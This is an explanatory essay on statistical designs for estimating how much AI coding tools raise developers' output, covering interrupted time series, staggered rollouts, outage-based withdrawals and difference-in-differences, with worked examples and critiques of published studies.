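A comparison series can help separate the tool's effect from some other changes that happened at the same time. It records the same outcome in a group that did not get the tool, or a different outcome that the tool should not affect. *The use of segmented regression for evaluation of an interrupted time series* explains that an interrupted time series with a comparison group allows the two groups to have different trends beforehand, unlike a simple difference-in-differences design. The analyst projects each group's earlier trend forward and compares how far the two groups depart from their projections.

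Suppose a second office of the company has no access to the tool. Its trend predicts 60 merged changes in week 25, but it merges 63 because both offices got a faster test system that week. The first office merges 133, against a projected 125. If the test system added the same number of changes in both offices, the tool's effect is 8 − 3 = 5 changes. If it raised both totals by the same percentage, 5%, it added 6.25 changes in the first office, and the tool's effect is only 1.75. One week's totals fit both assumptions, so the analyst has to choose between them based on knowledge of the work.

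*Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) used simulated data to test four ways of including a comparison series in the model: separate trends for the two groups, a difference-in-differences version, a single series of the difference between the groups, and the comparison group's output as a predictor of the treated group's.

### Bayesian structural time series

Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed the last of these approaches at Google. Their model replaces the fixed straight line with a trend that can drift:

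$$y_t = \mu_t + \gamma_t + \beta^{\top} x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \delta_t + \eta_{\mu,t}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta_{\delta,t}$$

The trend has level μ_t and slope δ_t, and random shocks η change both a little each period. γ_t is the seasonal effect, x_t is the vector of comparison series, and β holds their weights. With many candidate series, some could match the past by luck. The model therefore uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives each series a substantial chance of having a weight of exactly zero, and averages over many possible selections of series.

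The analyst fits the model to the period before the change. The software then uses the comparison series' later values to simulate thousands of paths the outcome could have taken without the change. Subtracting each path from the observed outcome gives a range of possible effects. The range widens with time because a drifting trend becomes harder to predict. The estimate still depends on the assumption that the change did not affect the comparison series.

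Brodersen and colleagues checked the method against a randomized experiment on a six-week advertising campaign in 95 of 190 regions of the United States. In the experiment, the campaign increased visits to the advertiser's website by an estimated 19% to 22%. The method estimated an increase of 22% (interval 13% to 30%) using the untreated regions as comparison series, and 21% (12% to 30%) using only web searches related to the industry. But six weeks of advertising is an easy case, and in simulations the estimates became much less reliable when the relationship between the series started to change faster partway through, as might happen in a year when AI changes how everyone programs.

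Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, applied the method to Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026. For comparison, they randomly divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups and used each group's daily average as one series. They fitted the model to the 461 days before that week and projected the 115 days from its start. Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests per day than projected (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Everyone already had an AI assistant in their code editor, so this is the uplift from adding command-line agents to that assistant.

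As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%), so the model predicted adopters' output reasonably well when nothing had changed. But the engineers chose to adopt the tools, and if many did so because a coding-heavy project began in January, the 24% estimate includes the project's effect too.

### Timing problems in software data

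The weeks just before a tool arrives are a bad baseline if engineers know it is coming. Engineers expecting an agent in week 25 may put off ten tedious changes from the two weeks before and merge them once they have it. This lowers the end of the old trend and raises the start of the new one, so the jump looks too large. *Impact of pharmaceutical policy interventions on utilization of antipsychotic medicines*, a study of drug policies in Finland and Portugal, left out the four months before each policy for this reason, and found similar results when it repeated the analysis with those months included.

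Many teams merge little code in late December, so if a tool arrives in early January, output will jump even if the tool is useless. Analysts can add terms for the calendar month, but they need more than a year of earlier data to separate a seasonal pattern from a trend, so the 24 weeks in the worked example would not be enough.

A short baseline also makes the projection imprecise. Suppose the weekly totals in the example have independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. The projected average for weeks 25 to 36 then has a standard error of about 2.8 using all 24 earlier weeks, but about 7.9 using only the last eight. With the larger error, an effect of 10.75 is hard to distinguish from zero. But Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that old data can mislead when the trend has since changed, and a series starting in 2023 would include several generations of AI tools.

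New models arrive before the effect of the last one has settled. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts public pull requests on GitHub that name particular Claude models. Those naming Opus 4.5 reached 2,348 in January 2026 and fell to 782 in February, when Opus 4.6 came out and those naming it rose from 13 to 4,639. An analyst who gives each model its own segment has to estimate a new jump and slope from only a few weekly points. The counterfactual for Opus 4.6 is also projected from work with Opus 4.5, which people were still learning to use.

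He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three model releases in their records of 802 developers. Their analysis attributed a 12% fall in pull requests to Sonnet 4.5, a further 19% fall to Opus 4.5 and an 85% rise to Opus 4.6. They then tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found a 21% fall. The analysis was evidently picking up other changes at the company, so these figures are not useful estimates of the models' effects.

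### Heavy and light users at 1mg

Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Intuition to Evidence*, studied 300 engineers at their employer, the Indian online pharmacy 1mg. The company built an AI tool, DeputyDev, and released its code review feature in September 2024 and its code generation feature in March 2025. The share of engineers using code generation rose from 4% in the first month to a peak of 83% in the sixth.

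To measure the effect of code generation, Kumar and colleagues compared the 30 heaviest users with the 30 lightest. They used January to March 2025 as the baseline and May to July as the period after, and left out April because people were still learning. The baseline includes the month of the release, when few people used the feature.

| Group | Lines shipped before | Lines shipped after | Change |
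|---|---|---|---|
| 30 heaviest users | 168,676 | 272,191 | +61% |
| 30 lightest users | 253,332 | 224,282 | −11% |

Kumar and colleagues' design is too weak to show that the difference of about 73 percentage points is a "robust treatment effect", as they call it. They grouped engineers by how much each one used the tool after its release, and usage depends on workload. An engineer who spent June on leave or in planning meetings would ship little code and use the tool little, even if the tool had no effect. A large new project would raise both code output and tool use.

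The heaviest users also started out shipping a third less code than the lightest, although the paper describes the groups as matched on past productivity. If some of the heaviest users had just had an unusually slow quarter, and some of the lightest an unusually busy one, the groups would have moved towards each other anyway. A longer monthly series for each group would help to show whether this happened, but the three-month baseline is too short.

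The study's other main result, a 31.8% improvement in review efficiency, uses a baseline of September 2024 to February 2025, when the AI reviewer was already running. The result averages the percentage drops in the time to complete a pull request, which fell from 150.5 to 99.6 hours, and the review time within it, which fell from 128.8 to 90.5 hours. Kumar and colleagues also write that the improvement followed "process optimization interventions". The drops could come from those interventions, a better AI reviewer, code generation or a trend that had started earlier.

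### Did the order or the tool double output?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Active developers had averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025. In April 2026 they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

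An interrupted time series with a break in June 2025 would seem the natural way to study this. He and colleagues rejected it, because everyone received the order on the same date and its effect would be mixed with any other change at that time. One such change was Claude Code, which the company introduced at about the same time as the order. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design, in which each developer's "before" ends when that developer first uses an AI tool. The model for developer i in month t is

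$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where y is the number of pull requests and α_i is the developer's own usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer uses Cursor or Claude Code, and Post is 1 after the order. The analysis covers the 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 113 never used either tool according to the usage logs.

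Using a tool was associated with 42% more pull requests, while the period after the order was associated with only 10% more. That 10% may come from AI use that the logs missed, since 36 of the 113 developers counted as non-users had written pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored. When He and colleagues counted those 36 as users, the change after the order fell to nearly zero.

The timing also suggests that the tool caused the gain. Developers' output was flat before they first used AI, then rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and double its earlier level after nine. Pull requests grew larger, whereas they should have shrunk if people had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Splitting should also have raised the count soon after the order, for users and non-users alike. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains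 at most a fifth of the gain.

But most developers started using Claude Code in the wave that the order set off, so the order probably caused part of the gain by getting them to use it. The size of that part depends on how many would have started anyway, and there is no similar company without an order to compare with. Some developers may also have responded to the order by installing Claude Code and changing their working habits in the same month. The non-users faced the same target, but they may have been the people who cared least about it.

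The size of the tool's effect is less certain than its direction. Estimates of the average gain from adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lowest are not clearly different from zero. He et al. prefer a stricter model that removes changes common to all developers in a given month. In that model, output jumps by about 12% at first use and rises further as people use AI more, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level at April 2026 levels of use. The further gain is less certain to be causal, because developers who write more code also accumulate more AI use.

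On a logarithmic scale, 1.46 is about half of the 2.09-fold rise. Users and non-users shared the other half, which may include the effects of better models and unlogged AI use as well as things unrelated to AI. If the company had scheduled teams to start using the tools at different times, as in a multiple-baseline design, the start dates would not have depended on who was keenest to meet the target.

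## Multiple-baseline designs for staggered starts

In a multiple-baseline design, several people, teams or tasks start the same treatment at different, planned times, and researchers track each one before and after its own start. When a whole company gets an AI tool in the same week, researchers can mistake the effect of a reorganization that week for an effect of the tool. If four teams get the tool in four different months, and each team's output rises only in the month that team gets it, one reorganization can't explain all four rises.

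### How staggered starts rule out a single outside event

Behaviour analysts, who study how people's surroundings change what they do, developed multiple-baseline designs for experiments with few participants. They often showed that a treatment worked by removing it and checking whether the old behaviour came back, but this isn't always possible. Baer, Wolf and Risley (1968), in *Some Current Dimensions of Applied Behavior Analysis*, suggested leaving the first change in place and applying the treatment to a second behaviour that had not yet changed. If that behaviour then changed too, they wrote, "evidence is accruing that the experimental variable is indeed effective".

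The invented figures below show the same logic using the merged changes per week of four software teams. A coding agent adds 4 changes a week to each team's output once the team gets it. All four teams get a faster test system in week 9, which adds 3 changes a week to each team's output.

| Team | Agent arrives | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
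| A | week 5 | 20 | 24 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| B | week 9 | 30 | 30 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| C | week 13 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 32 |
| D | week 17 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 22 |

In week 9, weekly changes rose by 7 in team B and by 3 in teams C and D, which didn't have the agent yet, so 3 of B's 7 must have another cause. The remaining 4 match the rises in the other teams when they got the agent. An analyst who had only team B's data would credit the agent with all 7.

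*Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* (Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of rival explanation. Some influences build up with time, as when engineers get to know their code. Others build up with the number of measurement sessions, for example if people work differently once they know someone is measuring them. Events such as the new test system affect work from a particular date. The paper therefore requires the starts to differ in calendar date, days of baseline and sessions of baseline. Session effects are less of a concern with logs, because they record work without interrupting it.

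Comparing treated teams with waiting ones also assumes that the treatment affects only the team that receives it and that outside events affect every team in a similar way (Kazdin and Kopel, 1975). If team A's engineers had shown the others how to use the agent in week 5, all four teams would have improved at the same time, and an analyst would wrongly have attributed the improvement to an outside event.

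### The dispute over nonconcurrent baselines

In a concurrent design, researchers observe all the teams over the same weeks, as in the table. In a nonconcurrent design, they might study one team from January to March and another from May to July. Hayes, and separately Watson and Workman, proposed the nonconcurrent design in 1981 because patients with the same problem seldom arrive at a clinic at the same time.

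Most textbooks rate nonconcurrent designs as weaker. When the treated person changes, researchers have no data from the same date on anyone else, so they can't check whether people still waiting for treatment changed too. Slocum and colleagues reply that this check is less informative than it looks, because a waiting team's steady output doesn't rule out an event that affected only the treated team, such as its best engineer returning from leave. They rely on repetition instead. If three starts are far enough apart that no single event could explain two of the rises in output, explaining all three without the treatment would require three separate coincidences. Nonconcurrent designs also allow longer gaps between starts without making anyone wait months for treatment.

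Five commentaries followed, and Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) answered them in *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs*. In two, the commentators agreed that neither concurrent nor nonconcurrent designs are better in general. In two others, they accepted nonconcurrent designs as rigorous but still thought concurrent ones somewhat stronger. Only Kennedy held that nonconcurrent designs do not control for outside events.

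Repeating the comparison across teams makes coincidence a less likely explanation for a rise in output. Suppose each team has one separate event in half a year that raises its output, and that the event is equally likely to fall in any of the 26 weeks. The chance that it falls in the week the team gets the agent is 1 in 26. The chance that this happens to all three teams in a study is 1 in 17,576. But this calculation assumes that the events are independent and fall at random. Companies often begin projects at the start of a quarter, and if they also hand out new tools then, the coincidence becomes likely for every team.

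The dispute matters less for a company with deployment logs than for a clinic. The logs cover all the teams over the same weeks, so a concurrent comparison takes almost no extra work. The comparison is also useful because new models, code freezes and holidays affect many teams at once.

### How many teams and how many weeks

The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, requires a study to make at least three attempts to show an effect, at three different points in time (quoted in Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin, 2010). Slocum and colleagues also consider three baselines enough when the gaps between starts are long, there is no particular reason to expect outside events, and the results are clear and similar. Slow or uneven effects require more baselines.

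Version 4.0 of the Clearinghouse's handbook (2017) added that a multiple-baseline study needs at least six phases, each with at least five data points, to earn the top rating. Three teams supply six phases, one before and one after each team's start. The four teams in the table would miss the top rating because A has only four weekly totals before its start and D has only four afterwards. CEC Division for Research (2019), part of a professional body for special education, objected that the five-point rule ignored established standards and logic for such studies. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022) has since issued version 5.0.

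Software researchers can easily meet a five-point rule by counting output every day, but the daily counts add little information if one code freeze lowers all five. The number of teams is harder to increase, and it limits what the data can prove.

### Randomizing the order of starts

If teams start in a random order, researchers can calculate a p-value without modeling how output varies from week to week. *Single case intervention research in the health sciences* recommends this kind of randomization to make conclusions more valid.

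Four teams can start in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders. Before looking at the data, the researchers choose a measure of the effect, such as each team's change from the four weeks before its start to the four weeks after, summed over the teams. In the table, this sum is 4 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 19. They then assume that the agent had no effect on any team's output. The table would then contain the same numbers whatever the order, so they can recalculate the sum for each of the other 23 orders. For example, if A and B had swapped places, the sum would be 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 11.

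| Sum of the four changes | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| 19 | 1 (the actual order) |
| 11 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |

The p-value is the share of orders with a sum at least as large as the actual one, here 1/24, or 0.042. Exactly one team starts in week 9 in every order, so the test system adds 3 to all 24 sums and does not change the p-value. The p-value is exact even when neighbouring weeks are correlated, whereas that correlation made the standard errors of an interrupted time series too small.

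With four teams, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/24, or about 0.042. If noise lets one other order beat the actual one, the p-value doubles to 0.083. With three teams, there are only six orders, so the smallest p-value is about 0.17. With six teams, there are 720 orders, so the smallest p-value is 0.0014, and the result stays at or below 0.05 even if 35 other orders beat the actual one. Researchers can also randomize the exact week each team starts. If each of the four teams has its own window of three possible weeks, there are 24 × 3⁴ = 1,944 possible schedules.

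This test requires that the starting order was actually drawn at random. If a manager chose the order, the 24 possible orders were not equally likely, and the share of orders with a larger sum is not a valid p-value.

### The stepped-wedge trial

Medical researchers use nearly the same design under the name of stepped-wedge trial. Groups such as hospitals or villages move from no treatment to treatment in a random order, one step at a time, until all of them have it. Behaviour analysts traditionally inspect a few long series one by one. Stepped-wedge trials usually have more groups and a statistical model, in its simplest form

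$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_t + \theta D_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here Y_it is the output of team i in period t, α_i is the team's usual level, and β_t is whatever raises or lowers all teams in that period. D_it is 1 once the team has the agent, θ is the agent's effect, and e_it is noise. For the table, the model gives θ = 4, which is correct. Subtracting the average output of all periods without the agent from that of all periods with it gives 7.8. This is too high partly because periods with the agent tend to come later, after the test system arrived, and partly because team D, the least productive, waited longest for the agent.

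The design is only partly a randomized experiment. The teams that have the agent in week 10 were chosen at random, so they can be fairly compared with the teams still waiting that week, as in an ordinary trial. But the move from working without the agent to working with it is not random, because every team makes it as the year goes on. Comparing a team with its own past therefore mixes the agent's effect with everything else that changed, and the β_t terms remove only the changes that all teams share. In weeks 17 to 20 no team is waiting, so teams with the agent can't be compared with teams without it. If the effect grows as people learn, a single θ can also be misleading, a problem that the newer estimators for unplanned staggered adoption address.

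This design is less demanding for developers than METR's trials were. They wait for a tool instead of giving up one they already use, and everyone eventually gets it. Companies sometimes agree to randomize access. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) report that Microsoft, Accenture and a third company each gave a coding assistant to a random subset of developers in the ordinary course of business. The three trials included 4,867 developers, but the estimated 26% rise in completed tasks still had a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a study of four teams is unlikely to detect a modest gain.

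### Taking the tool away

A withdrawal design removes the treatment and then restores it, often more than once. HHS Office of Population Affairs' *Using Single-Case Designs to Build Evidence* (2025) gives the common ABAB pattern as an example. A is a phase without the treatment, and B is a phase with it. If output rises in both B phases and falls back in between, a one-off event is an unlikely cause. The design works well for a treatment whose effect ends when the treatment does, such as an on-screen reminder.

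The effects of AI tools can carry over from one phase to the next. Engineers may keep using a technique they learned from the tool, so output stays high after the tool is removed and the tool looks less useful than it was. They may be out of practice at work they used to do themselves, which pushes output below its old level and makes the tool look more useful. Or they may put work off until the tool returns, which lowers output in the phase without it and raises output in the next.

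*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found signs of these last two effects when ten frequent users of AI models, most of them students, went without them for four working days. Some participants postponed or abandoned tasks, and one said they had a pile of work to start once the study ended. Others accepted lower quality, or worked overtime because tasks took longer than they expected. All ten said that AI had got in the way of building their skills, and a junior developer said they couldn't catch a bug because they were used to copying code back and forth. Another participant would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. The study did not measure output and had no comparison group, so it shows how carry-over can happen but not how large it is.

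### Outages as unplanned withdrawals

An AI service outage takes the tool away from all its users at a time nobody chose. Developers can't opt out, and without warning they can't hold back tasks. But an outage measures how much people depend on the tool that day, which differs from how much more they produce because they have it.

Suppose a team merges 26 changes a day with AI and would merge 20 if it had never had AI, an uplift of 30%. When the tool goes down for a day, the team could still merge 20 changes, but it postpones 7 and merges 13. The next day, with the tool back, it merges its usual 26 plus the 7 it postponed, for a total of 33. Comparing the outage with a normal day would make AI appear to double output. Over the two days together, the team merges 46 changes instead of 52, and the shortfall of 6 equals the true daily gain.

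Adding the catch-up day corrects for postponed work but not for changed skills. If the team is so out of practice that it can make only 17 changes without the tool, the two-day method gives an uplift of 53%. If it has learned enough from the tool to make 23, the method gives 13%. Switching to another company's model, or merging work that an agent finished before the outage, would also make the loss look smaller.

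One study found lasting gains from learning at a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies to support staff. During outages of a few minutes to a few hours, staff who had used the assistant still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. The gain was small if the outage came one month after adoption and larger after three months, and it appeared only among staff who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely at first. *When the Scaffold Stays On (2026)* calls this result an exception in a literature that mostly measures people while they have the tool. An analyst who compared outages with normal hours would have concluded that the assistant did little, although it may have taught people to work faster. The estimates are noisy because outages were rare, and customers may have asked about different things during them.

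The longest interruption that researchers have used in this way was Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began around April 1, 2023 over privacy concerns and lasted four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI (2024)* compared GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain in the week before and the week after the ban began. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology (2023)*, used only Austria and France for comparison, and its preferred measure was software releases. According to *Beyond Code (2025)*, the later version found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but that less experienced users produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

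This is weak evidence about AI's uplift even for 2023. ChatGPT was four months old, so few people had reorganized their work around it, and some may have bypassed the ban. The second week also included Good Friday, a public holiday in Spain but not in Italy, so lower output in Spain could hide a small loss in Italy unless the analysis accounts for the holiday. Losing a tool that now writes much of a company's code would probably reduce output more.

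Stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially for firms with fresh news, according to a paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). The fall is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT at the time, but some of them may have traded later instead. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses unexpected outages to study whether ChatGPT leads small investors to trade alike.

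Reports about coding tools are often anecdotes. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a startup founder's claim that productivity in Silicon Valley fell 90% after Claude went down on 24 February 2026. A company could get a much better estimate from its own logs by comparing output during the outage and the following days with output on similar days, and by checking how much work people moved to other tools.

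### How well the design fits software teams

Teams at one company share code and reviewers, so spillover is likely. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that AI agents increase review times and the share of changes that need revision. In the example, suppose team A's extra code takes up so much of the shared reviewers' time that B, C and D each merge one fewer change in weeks 5 to 8. A has gained 4 changes, but the gap between A and the waiting teams has grown by 5.

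Choosing teams with separate code and reviewers reduces this spillover. It also makes the teams less likely to share outside events, so the waiting teams are a poorer check on the treated one. Slocum and colleagues would accept this weaker check and rely on repeated rises within teams as each one starts. This is reasonable for software if the starts are far apart, but new models arrive every few months and affect even teams that share no code.

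A different problem arises when something else moves from team to team along with the tool. Horner and Machalicek, in one of the five commentaries, imagined three teachers sharing a single copy of an enjoyable social studies course. Each class gets the course just as it starts the treatment under study, so all three improve and the improvement looks like an effect of the treatment. Slocum and colleagues answer that this would require three perfectly timed coincidences. In a company, however, the rollout plan itself may make the changes coincide. For example, a specialist might spend a month with each team to set up the agent, and tidy the team's tests while there. Neither staggering the starts nor randomizing their order can separate the two changes, so the study estimates the combined effect of the agent and the specialist. The same happens if a scarce new model moves from team to team along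 with extra computing power.

Managers often give an AI agent to the keenest teams first. Each team serves as its own baseline, so it doesn't matter if a keen team has always produced more. But a start date that depends on the work can bias the estimate, as when a team asks for the agent just before a project with a lot of new code. Keen teams may also gain more from the agent, in which case the first results overstate what later teams will get. Drawing lots for the start dates keeps them independent of the work, and averaging over all the teams avoids relying on unrepresentative early results. A manager who insists on starting with volunteers can still randomize the order among them.

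The most serious limitation is that few developers now have a period without AI to use as a baseline. Because so many of today's supposed non-users have their own AI tools, *Writing vs shipping code* matches each developer who adopts a tool with another developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. A planned rollout can't use past developers this way because it needs teams that are waiting now. If those teams use last year's model while they wait, the study estimates the uplift of the new model over the old one.

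Measuring that effect with the schedule in the table takes 20 weeks, by which time another model may have replaced the one under study. Shorter steps would help, but people need time to learn what a new model can do. The waiting teams must also be unable to get the new model elsewhere. An AI laboratory can guarantee this while the model is available only inside the laboratory, but a company that buys its AI can't once the model is on sale.

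## Difference-in-differences between adopters and non-adopters

Developers often start using an AI tool whenever they like, and the logs show only who adopted it and when. Difference-in-differences uses non-adopters to estimate how the adopters' output would have changed without the tool. The estimated effect is the change in adopters' output minus the change in non-adopters' output over the same period.

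### Parallel trends

Write Ȳ for average output, A for adopters and N for non-adopters. The estimate is

$$\left(\bar Y^{A}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{A}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar Y^{N}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{N}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Suppose adopters go from 20 to 30 pull requests a month, and non-adopters from 20 to 26. The estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4 pull requests a month. The subtraction removes anything that raised both groups' output equally, such as a faster test system. It also removes fixed differences between the groups, such as adopters always having been more skilled.

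The estimate is correct if adopters would also have gained 6 without the tool. This assumption is called parallel trends. If adopters took up the tool because a coding-heavy project was starting, they might have gained 9 anyway, and the true effect would be only 1.

Hidden AI use causes the opposite error, making the estimate too low. Suppose 4 of the non-adopters' 6 extra pull requests came from AI use that the logs didn't record. Without AI, they would have gained only 2. If the adopters would also have gained 2 without AI, the tool's effect is 10 − 2 = 8, twice the estimate of 10 − 6 = 4. The uplift is then 36% (30 against 22) instead of 15% (30 against 26). Logs often fail to record AI use, as happened at the company that ordered its developers to double their output.

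As with a comparison series, the estimate also depends on whether we assume that, without the tool, both groups would have grown by the same amount or by the same percentage. If adopters go from 40 to 50 while non-adopters go from 20 to 26, the tool appears to add 4 under the first assumption and subtract 2 under the second. The choice of assumption matters less when the groups start at similar levels, which is one reason researchers match each adopter with similar non-adopters. Synthetic controls extend this matching by weighting the comparison units.

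### Event-study plots and pre-trend tests

An event-study plot shows the gap between the two groups for each month before and after adoption. The usual model is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \sum_{h \neq -1} \beta_h\, \mathbf{1}[t - E_i = h] + e_{it}$$

Here α_i is developer i's usual output, λ_t is whatever affects everyone in month t, and E_i is the month developer i adopted the tool. The term in square brackets picks out the observation h months after adoption. Each β_h is the gap between adopters and non-adopters in that month, relative to the gap in the month before adoption. If the trends were parallel, the values of β_h before adoption should be close to zero, and a pre-trend test checks whether they could all be zero.

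Passing the test makes parallel trends more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the assumption is about what would have happened after the adoption date without adoption. A developer who installs an agent on the day a big project begins can have a flat trend before adoption and then a jump that the project caused.

The test can also miss a real difference in trends. Suppose adopters' output was already growing one percentage point a month faster than the comparison group's, and each monthly estimate has a margin of error of eight points. The gap six months before adoption differs from the gap just before adoption by only five points, which is within that margin of error. Six months after adoption, the same drift has added seven points to the apparent effect. Researchers can therefore also calculate how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn their result.

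### Why staggered adoption misleads the usual model

When people adopt a tool at different times, analysts have traditionally fitted what economists call a two-way fixed effects model, the same model used for stepped-wedge trials. It gives a single estimate of the tool's effect, which can be badly wrong if the effect changes over time. These invented figures illustrate the problem, assuming each team's output would grow by 1 a month without the tool.

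| Team | Adopts in | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 2 | 20 | 23 | 28 |
| B | month 3 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| C | never | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The tool raises team A's output by 2 in month 2 and by 6 in month 3, and raises team B's by 2 in month 3. The average of these three effects is 3.3.

If an analyst has data only on teams A and B, the model averages two comparisons. In month 2, A gained 3 and B gained 1, which gives the correct effect of 2. In month 3, B gained 3, and the model compares this with A's gain of 5. But A already had the tool, and its output rose partly because the team was getting better at using it. Subtracting A's gain gives an effect of −2 for B. The average is zero, although the tool helped both teams in every month they had it.

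Econometricians call the second comparison "forbidden" because its comparison group has already had the treatment. Adding team C raises the estimate to 2, which is still too low because the model gives A's gain of 6 in month 3 a weight of zero. In longer data sets, some weights can be negative. If the tool's effect fades instead of growing, the error is in the opposite direction because subtracting the early adopters' decline makes the later adopters' gain look larger.

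The economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess avoid these comparisons by imputing, or filling in, the missing counterfactual. Their method has two steps:

1. Fit the unit levels and monthly effects using only observations without the tool. In the table, these are A's first month, B's first two months and all three of C's.
2. Use the fitted values to predict what each adopter would have produced without the tool, then average the differences between actual and predicted output.

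The predictions are 21 and 22 for team A and 32 for team B. The estimated effects are therefore 2, 6 and 2, which average to the correct 3.3. Imputation still relies on parallel trends, and hidden AI use by team C would bias the estimates.

### Cursor in open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used imputation to study 806 public GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that never had such a file but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months. They tracked each project's monthly output and ran a program that checks code for possible faults and measures how hard the code is to understand.

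On average, adopters added 28.6% more lines of code than predicted, but the number of commits did not rise significantly. The gains lasted only two months. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month. Warnings about possible faults rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high.

The researchers also analysed the same data with two-way fixed effects and a method by Callaway and Sant'Anna. That method estimates a separate effect for the projects that adopted in each month, comparing them only with projects that had not yet adopted. Asterisks mark estimates that differ significantly from zero.

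| Outcome | Two-way fixed effects | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +17.8%* | +2.6% | −0.7% |
| Lines added | +82.7%* | +28.6%* | +53.6%* |
| Warnings | +18.5%* | +30.3%* | −10.5% |
| Complexity | +26.0%* | +41.6%* | −3.8% |

The two newer methods show almost no rise in commits, whereas the traditional model shows a clear one. This difference would be expected if early adopters' output was falling back while others were starting to adopt.

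The finding about quality is less certain than the study's title suggests. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gives less precise estimates here because few projects adopted Cursor in any one month. But its 95% interval for complexity is about −23% to +20%, so imprecision alone probably doesn't explain why its estimate differs from the imputation model's 42%. The imputation model also adjusts for each month's lines of code and number of contributors, which Cursor may itself have changed, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses only values from before adoption. He, Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot resolve the disagreement.

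They offer two explanations for the short-lived gain. More complex code may slow later work, but by their estimate complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain. They think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped, and they support this by showing that output stayed higher in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration. But this check includes only months with at least one commit to that file, so it leaves out an adopter's completely inactive months.

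The study estimates the effect of Cursor compared with whatever developers used before, which often included other AI. Its data end in August 2025, and later tools are much more capable.

### Agents with and without earlier AI tools

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied nearly the same design to coding agents that write whole pull requests. They used the date of a project's first pull request from an agent as its adoption date, and grouped projects by whether they had previously used an AI code editor.

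| | No earlier sign of an AI editor | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Projects (comparison projects) | 401 (606) | 117 (73) |
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

The second group's two output estimates and its rise in warnings are not significantly different from zero. The 95% interval for commits runs from about −14% to +23%, so a moderate gain is still possible.

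AI editors may have already produced most of the available gain. The two columns would then measure different effects, since the first compares agents with little or no visible AI and the second compares them with an AI editor. But the second group's projects were also much larger and busier, with a median of 740 pull requests against 122 in the first. Large projects may need more review before they can merge an agent's work, whether or not they used an AI editor first.

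The researchers included adopters only if they had at least ten pull requests from agents, all of which had to come after adoption. This rule excludes projects that tried an agent once and then became inactive, but comparison projects could become inactive at any time, so the estimated gains are probably too large in both groups of adopters. Two months before their first agent pull request, the projects that had used AI editors already had significantly higher code complexity than predicted, so agents cannot have caused all of the increase in complexity.

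### Comparing adopters with the year before

In both studies, the comparison projects may have used AI without leaving a trace. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) instead takes its comparison group from the previous year. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of Copilot use to study more than 100,000 developers. It sorts the tools into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request.

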